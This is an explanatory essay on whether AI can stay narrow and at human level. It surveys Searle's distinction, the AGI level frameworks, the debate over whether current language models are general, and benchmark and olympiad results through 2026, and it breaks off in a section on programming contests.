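# Narrow AI: can AI be kept specialised and at human level, and is it the only kind possible?

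## What do "narrow AI" and "weak AI" mean?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent in one field, or a few, and cannot carry that competence over to unrelated tasks. A chess program, for example, may beat every living player but cannot summarise a letter or recognise a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many writers also call narrow AI "weak AI", although the philosopher John Searle introduced that phrase in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for a view about whether computers have minds. Many narrow systems are powerful, though the word "weak" could easily suggest otherwise to a newcomer.

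### How the systems work

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI systems from ordinary computer programs, which are lists of instructions for doing a task. An AI system learns to do the task from data or experience, without anyone telling it how.

Nearly all prominent AI today is based on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical formula that turns one set of numbers (such as the pixels of a photograph) into another (such as a probability for each possible label). Its output for a given input depends on adjustable numbers in the formula, called parameters or weights. A big network has billions or trillions of them. To train the network, which means finding good values for its parameters, the designers define a score, such as the probability the network assigns to a photograph's correct label. An algorithm then works out which small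 changes to the parameters would raise the score, makes them, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Engineers don't pick the final values by hand, and people find them very hard to interpret.

Fine-tuning means training a network further after its main training, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A hospital might take a network that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on X-rays.

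How broad a network's abilities become depends a lot on the score it is trained to improve. A network scored only on winning at Go learns Go. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then refine, partly with people's judgements of its answers. The text records people doing many different tasks, and Aguirre points out that a network has to learn something of those tasks to predict the text well. GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI, developed abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. The result of this training is a general-purpose model, which can be used for many unrelated tasks. Aguirre estimates that training such a model takes roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations.

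### Searle's distinction is about minds

Weak AI, in Searle's paper, is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. The two terms refer to opinions about computers rather than kinds of machine, so a believer in strong AI and a believer in weak AI could disagree about the same program.

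Searle accepted weak AI but objected to the stronger view. His test case was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine understood the story.

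To test this, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rulebook, in English, for matching some Chinese symbols with others purely by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions about a story. By following the rules, he passes back symbols that answer them. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the people who write the rulebook get so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

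Searle's argument assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, because a room that gave bad answers would prove only that its rulebook was bad. He makes the same concession to critics who asked him to imagine a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and whose behaviour nobody can tell from a person's. He agreed that we would find it rational, even irresistible, to attribute a mind to such a robot if we knew nothing more about it, but he would stop doing so on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. He never argues that the robot would fail at anything. He even allows that an artefact could think, provided it duplicated the causal powers of the brain and did not merely run a program.

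The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. This dispute doesn't affect the range or quality of the machine's answers. Someone can consistently accept Searle's argument in full and expect machines that understand nothing to outperform every person at every intellectual task.

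### Where "narrow AI" came from

The contrast between narrow and general AI developed separately, among people who wanted to describe what systems could do. In an August 2005 Forbes essay, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined "narrow" AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples were algorithms that route e-mails and phone calls, diagnose heart disease, or fly and land aircraft. This early popular definition already had narrow systems performing at or above human level. According to the summary in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), the same essay called the opposite "strong" AI, meaning machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Kurzweil kept Searle's adjective but applied it to abilities instead of minds, which allowed "weak" to mean narrow.

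AI researchers who wanted to build general systems needed clearer terms. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel described most of the field as "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving, and said that some of these programs were extremely successful. Goertzel later replied to Kurzweil in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to a summary by Proulx (2007), he preferred "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to "strong AI" because it avoided Searle's definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and credit Goertzel and Shane Legg with making it popular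 among computer scientists from 2001.

The clearer terms never fully replaced the old ones. Aguirre's 2025 glossary gives "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI, but it also lists "AGI [weak]" for a general-purpose model at about the level of an average person. "Weak" can therefore mean without a mind, limited to one field, or general but unexceptional. "Narrow" is the safer word for the second meaning.

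*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) offers a practical test of whether a system is narrow. If the context or specification of its task changes a little, a narrow system typically needs people to reprogram or reconfigure it before it performs well again. Aguirre adds a test of predictability: a top chess program may make moves no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. Neither test draws a sharp line between narrow and general systems. Goertzel treats generality as a matter of degree, thinks unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources, and doubts that humans are as general as a system could be. Whether humans count as general at all is also disputed.

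### Breadth and level

The range of things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. The table sorts some familiar cases by both, with people classed as general.

| | No better than skilled people | Better than any person |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A voice assistant such as Siri | A chess engine (Stockfish); a protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) |
| **General** | A human novice; a large language model, on ratings from 2023 | No system, on the same ratings |

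Stockfish will beat someone who learned chess last week every time, but it will never cook, follow an argument or take up bookkeeping, as that person can. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is equally specialised and equally far ahead of people. The word "narrow" therefore sets no limit on how good a system can be at its task. A builder who wants a system that is both narrow and roughly human-level has to achieve each property separately. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, we could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. If he is right, confining a system to one field does little to limit its ability there and may even help to increase it.

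A Google DeepMind framework by Morris and colleagues divides performance more finely, into six levels, and generality into two categories. The examples are theirs and date from September 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, a compiler | Human workers hired through a computer service (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
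| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, toxicity detectors | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

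From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. To earn a rating in the general column, a system must reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 rated low because Morris and colleagues judged them competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues deliberately set Searle's question aside and rated what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, because there is no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

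The ratings in the general column have gone out of date fastest. By March 2025 Aguirre described the better language models as competitive with average people, and OpenAI's o3 with tools as possibly at expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. The grid also has weaknesses that newer ratings will not fix. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds on the grid but, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), objects that it makes generality all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. The objection seems right, because a model that handles chemistry, biology and medicine but no law or poetry has no obvious column in the original grid. A defender of narrow AI might want to build that sort of system.

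Human performance is also an unreliable yardstick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows up the 2023 framework, finds that existing efforts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance. Aguirre objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ hugely at any given task and a machine's abilities may be spread very differently from ours. The phrase can still be useful if it is tied to a particular task and group of people. For example, a chess program as strong as a good club player is at human level among club players, but it would lose easily to a grandmaster and seem unbeatable to a beginner.

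### Autonomy as a third property

Aguirre adds autonomy, which neither table shows. He analyses AI by autonomy (how far it acts without direction or oversight), generality (its scope and adaptability) and intelligence (its competence at cognitive tasks), and suggests reading "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence. People combine all three, but most software so far has not. For example, a system can excel at one game and do nothing else, or handle a broad range of tasks but need a human to check its work. Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when all three are high, and wants governments to prevent developers from building such systems.

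The word "narrow" refers only to generality, so a narrow system can be highly autonomous, as programs that play a whole game of Go without help already are. Thresholds for AGI vary a good deal between authors, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is close may simply have different thresholds in mind. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent" level, the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, best matches many existing definitions. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top experts at essentially everything, and concedes that no human has that kind of intelligence.

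### Three claims about narrow AI

Arguments in favour of narrow AI tend to slide between three claims, which need different evidence.

The feasibility claim is that engineers can build systems that stay at roughly human level without general intelligence. Its mildest form is plainly true, since voice assistants exist. The claim is more interesting for demanding fields such as medicine or programming, where competence may depend on a lot of general knowledge. Researchers can test it by training a model in one field and looking for ability outside it, by removing chosen abilities from a general model and trying to bring them back, or by trying to hold performance below a set level. One robust success would establish the claim for that field. A failure counts against the method used, and only many failures of different kinds would cast doubt on whether the aim is achievable.

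The near-term claim is that narrow AI is the most plausible form of AI in the coming years. This used to be obvious. Goertzel wrote in 2023 that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. Whether the claim holds now depends on how broad the most capable current systems are, whether specialist models still beat them, and how both are changing. Evidence on these questions quickly becomes outdated.

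The only-form claim is that narrow AI is the only form of AI anyone can ever build. Listing things that today's systems cannot do would not establish it, because it also covers every future system. It needs an argument from principle, either that general intelligence is an incoherent idea or that something prevents machines from having it. One machine with general intelligence would refute it. Searle's argument, which people sometimes cite in support of the claim, does not provide the principle needed, because it concludes that programs lack understanding and sets no limit on what they can do. It could support the claim if general intelligence were defined to require understanding, but the conclusion would then depend on that definition, and a mindless machine that could do every job a person can would still count as "narrow".

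The only-form claim implies the near-term claim. The reverse doesn't hold, because narrow systems might dominate for decades before general ones replace them. The only-form claim also doesn't imply the human-level half of the feasibility claim, because every AI system could be narrow and still far exceed any person in its own field, as Stockfish does in chess.

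## Are today's most capable systems still narrow?

A chess engine is plainly narrow. Large language models are the hard case for the near-term claim, because a single model can translate a contract, find the bug in a program and explain a tax rule without being reconfigured. Some academics now argue that these models already have general intelligence. Others reply that the models only look general because developers have trained them on so many things.

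### The case that general AI is already here

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It sets aside the view, held by the computer scientist Yann LeCun among others, that even humans lack general intelligence.

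Comparing AI with individuals matters because no one person can do everything that people collectively can. Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the essay that the four look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those domains). They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like ours.

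Chen and colleagues also think no single test could settle the matter, so they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what a machine needs to pass the Turing test. In that test, judges chat by text and try to tell machines from people. In a March 2025 study from the same university, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues believe the best models have reached the expert tier, and point out that hardly any human reaches the superhuman one.

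Much of the essay answers objections. Philosophers scrutinised several of these answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

One objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, one of the commenters, pointed out that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses the physical part of what humans can do as an "anthropocentric bias". Limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as most definitions of AGI do, would easily fix this.

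Another objection is that the models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this reply too hasty, because general intelligence might plausibly require a system to form new goals in new situations and to transfer its knowledge between fields. Chen and colleagues seem to be right about goals, at least where narrowness is concerned, because a system that waits for questions can still answer them on any subject, but Conner's point about transfer is harder to dismiss.

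Chen and colleagues are less convincing on learning. A child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to get good plays as well as one who took a year. But both masters can keep learning. A closer comparison would be a master who can never permanently learn another opening, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it.

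The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) identifies a further problem in the essay, which slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system can be general, in the sense that nobody has confined it to one kind of task, without matching people across most of what they do. The essay's evidence shows that language models are general in this looser sense, which already counts against the near-term claim, but it is much less clear that they match people across most cognitive tasks.

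### The replies

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. (*Nature* published a shorter version as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.) They read the earlier literature as using the term for flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. A benchmark, which is a standard set of problems for testing models, is a more limited measure because it isolates a skill under controlled conditions. Developers with a financial stake in the result can also train on the benchmark itself or on closely similar problems, so their models may do well on the test and badly in a setting that differs only modestly from it.

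Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that models stayed accurate on medical tests even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes. A model that can do well without key inputs is probably exploiting some pattern in the test instead of reasoning about the patient.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that a system's good performance is weak evidence of how it works. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Nobody would conclude from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as people did, but they were confident in cases where people held back for lack of evidence. The pigeon experiment is a good example because the birds' skill was confined to one task. The news study shows that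 models judge differently from people, but this is less relevant to narrowness, because a system can work differently from a person and still do a very wide range of things.

In another letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models as if both were black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce their behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers do know the principle behind a language model, which is trained to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish that a machine has AGI, someone would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

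It's hard to see how any engineered system could pass that test, since a mechanism always produces its behaviour. By the same reasoning, neuroscientists who fully explained the brain would have explained human intelligence away. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a cleaner version of the worry on Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a good reply stored for every possible input, could handle any typed task without being at all intelligent. He may well be right, but that table would also have an enormous range, and range is what separates narrow systems from general ones. Like Searle's Chinese room, these arguments concern whether a machine's performance counts as intelligence.

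The demand for transfer does concern range, and researchers can test it.

### Scores for ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by statistically analysing more than a century of human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper specifies tasks for testing ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a score of 100% as AGI.

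| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
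| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 earned some credit for nine of the ten abilities and full marks for two, while a chess engine would score close to zero on these tasks, so GPT-5 is clearly a different sort of system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks, which is probably the fairest short description of GPT-5.

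The total is less trustworthy than the individual rows. People grade the tasks by hand and can reasonably disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weighting is also a choice, and warn that a system could score 90% while crippled by a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent. Adding up the scores also lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure based on how well the abilities hold together.

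A more basic limitation is that this framework doesn't test for transfer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework defines breadth as covering many domains and doesn't require a system to cope with novel conditions. A developer could in principle raise every score by training on each ability separately. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and later models have improved most on the kind of problem meant to expose such training.

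### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark has 135 game environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

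The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, squares the result, and caps it at 100%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and an AI that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI can therefore finish many levels slowly and still get a low total score.

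The models play the games through a harness, software that shows the model the state of the game and passes the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize uses one standard harness for every company's models, but some have also played through a harness with features from their own developer.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | With developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release (Claude Opus 4.6, after rescoring) | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
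| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 7.8% was already a large jump from the 0.43% that the previous version had scored three months earlier. Alberto, who cites the earlier score in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, still found it scandalous that a model capable of advanced mathematics failed at games most people can pick up. OpenAI was puzzled too. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) contrasts the low score with the model's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

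Memory limits explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier, lower score on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to keep starting its thinking again, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to all customers, but he rules out software built specially for the benchmark.

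GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ for a similar reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard scores are the right ones for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score seems at least as relevant to whether a system is narrow, because remembering earlier reasoning is useful for almost any task. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. In a statement OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this effectively human parity on the benchmark.

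With a special-purpose harness, by contrast, a model can behave like a narrow system. Shortly after the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar environment with a harness people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar environment.

Sceptics can still ask whether developers have trained their newer models on similar games. Claude Opus 5 came out after ARC-AGI-3 and its format were public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same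 genre, but his test can't show whether Anthropic did this. The same doubt applies to Astra, which is newer still. Its score makes it very hard to argue that language models can't handle unfamiliar tasks, but we don't know how unfamiliar a task can get before they fail.

### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

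METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail very few. The next figure on the chart may therefore depend more on a handful of very long tasks than on the model's ability.

Even a reliable horizon would be weak evidence of generality. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a system that was only good at programming could score very well. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that covers a wider range of tasks by combining many benchmarks into one number. The highest score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But a single number can rise because of large gains in a few fields, so it can't show that a system's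 abilities are getting more even.

### Uneven ability and weak learning

Today's models have very uneven abilities. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the newest models, Todd judged them superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost all humans at some ordinary things. These included managing a project for more than a couple of days (such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom), navigating simple websites, dealing with scammers, and knowing how confident to be in a statement.

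Lists like this go out of date quickly. Todd added that the best models couldn't finish a Pokémon game, but by July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. A system can also be uneven without being narrow. People have uneven abilities too, though their weak points are more familiar to us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which an uneven system could have.

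Weak continual learning is a better argument for calling today's systems narrow. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills from experience and keeping them. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, which covers tasks such as recalling a person's name from the day before or applying a new accounting format explained earlier in the week. Users can work around the problem by giving the model more text at once or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol are a similar workaround, and ARC-AGI-3 only shows that they are good enough for one game at a time.

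Suppose a company hires a bookkeeper and also starts using a language model. On the first day, the model may be better at most of the work. After a year, the bookkeeper has learned which suppliers send wrong invoices and how the owner likes problems explained, while the model has only what fits in its notes. If it needs a skill that notes can't convey, the developer has to train it again. This resembles Goertzel's practical test of a narrow system, which is whether people have to reconfigure it when the task changes.

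The argument has limits, because weak continual learning restricts the range of things a model can learn to do after release but not the very wide range it can already do. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and doubted that such deficits remove general intelligence. A person who can't form new memories may still be able to talk sensibly about hundreds of subjects.

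### When do experts expect AGI?

Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters mean different things by general AI. A July 2026 list on the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" system. The earlier date is for a single system that can pass tests including a Turing test, a school-level mathematics exam and an old video game. The later date is for a system that can do tasks including a longer, adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it.

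The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert predicted AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) predicted 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has said elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

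Individual forecasters often expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that it could arrive in five years. He may have meant the "Competent" level in his company's framework (matching the median skilled adult) or something more demanding. Todd prefers to forecast something more specific. He gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research and development will arrive before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon afterwards.

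OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether Astra qualifies, since OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks. Skill at unfamiliar puzzle games doesn't show whether a system can do work such as accounting.

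### What a defender of the near-term claim can still say

A late date for AGI gives less support to the near-term claim than it may seem to, because a system can fall well short of AGI and still be far too broad to count as narrow. GPT-5, which scored 57%, is an example. Calling everything short of AGI "narrow" would rescue the claim but make it nearly empty. On the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, a machine that outperformed nearly all professionals in every office job but one would then still be "narrow".

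A more serious defence rests on continual learning. Its defenders can grant that the best models are broad, but argue that this breadth comes from developers adding new abilities by training, and that the models themselves can't master an unfamiliar job and retain what they learned. This may remain true for years. But the defence depends on a particular gap persisting, and the gap that ARC-AGI-3 exposed in March had mostly closed by September. A system that learned a new occupation over several months, without retraining by its developer, would refute this defence.

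The defender could also concede that the most capable systems are broad and argue that the most useful ones are narrow. Hospitals, banks and factories don't need a model that can write poetry, and they might prefer a specialist model that is cheaper or more accurate at the task they need done. Narrow AI could then remain the most common kind in use, even though broader systems exist. How likely this is depends on how well specialist models perform in their own fields compared with general-purpose ones.

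## Do specialised systems still outperform general ones?

Whether specialised systems still outperform general ones depends on the field and on how the specialised systems were built. Engineers built AlphaFold and Stockfish from scratch, each for one job. Many other "specialists" are general-purpose models that a developer has trained further for one field. These models get much of their ability from their broad training, so when they outperform general models, it is weaker evidence for narrow AI.

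### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 the best AI result came from two specialised systems, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind (2024), which built both, reported a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof needed many practice problems in Lean, but few existed, so DeepMind automated the translation of ordinary problems and produced about 80 million, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs and having Lean check them. For a very hard problem,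 it could also train on just that problem and variations it generated. It solved three of the 2024 problems, including the hardest. But the two systems took two to three days over the four problems they solved between them, while the students had nine hours for all six, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026).

A year later, general-purpose models did better. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal, writing their proofs in ordinary language and keeping to the students' time limits. Only about a tenth of the human contestants won gold that year, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the company had reached its score "not via narrow, task-specific methodology"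 but through general advances in training and in the use of computation while answering. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't formally entered the contest. Former medallists therefore graded its proofs for the company, and the official markers never confirmed the score.

Other general-purpose models were much weaker. The best ones tested in *MathArena* (2025) scored slightly under 40% on the same problems. Huang and Yang (2025) got gold-level results from models of this kind by having them repeatedly check and repair their own proofs (*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*). A general model may need a procedure like this to do well at proofs, but the procedure itself contains little specialised mathematical knowledge.

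AI models achieved perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reported one for dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, and HotNews.ro reported one for Huawei. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das then announced perfect scores for four more models, three from companies best known for general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI) and one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. These four scores are less reliable because AI agents based on Claude graded the answers, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). If the four scores are correct, olympiad problems are now too easy to show whether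 specialised or general models are better at mathematics.

An experiment at the chip company NVIDIA gives a better idea of what specialised training adds. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with a general-purpose model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and made two versions tuned for mathematical proofs. One version learned to write, check and repair proofs from about 415,000 examples generated by another AI model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems itself and training strengthened whatever led to good proofs.

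All three versions then attempted the same 30 problems, worth 210 points in total. Each version wrote 128 proofs per problem, judged them, and revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. Three models from other companies did the final scoring.

| Score out of 210 | General model | Tuned on examples | Tuned by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 |
| After round 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 |
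| After round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 |
| Final, with unapproved proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 |

The first three rows count only the problems for which a model had approved one of its own proofs. The last row adds its best attempt at each of the others. Tuning on examples doubled the score in the first round, but the general model had almost caught up by the eighth. Specialised training mostly saved computation, although the version tuned by reinforcement learning still led by 18 points at the end.

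Even this lead may be slightly overstated. Moshkov and colleagues used an earlier run of the general model to pick problems of varying difficulty, and a third of the set consisted of problems it had failed in that run. The tuned versions had no similar handicap. But the tuned versions were much better at spotting bad proofs. In a separate check, the general model accepted 32% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 12% for the version tuned by reinforcement learning and 5% for the one tuned on examples. A system that combined all three versions scored 30 points at the 2026 olympiad, one above the gold threshold.

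### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-tuned system with a general one more directly. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI started with o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming problems and added a contest strategy its engineers designed.

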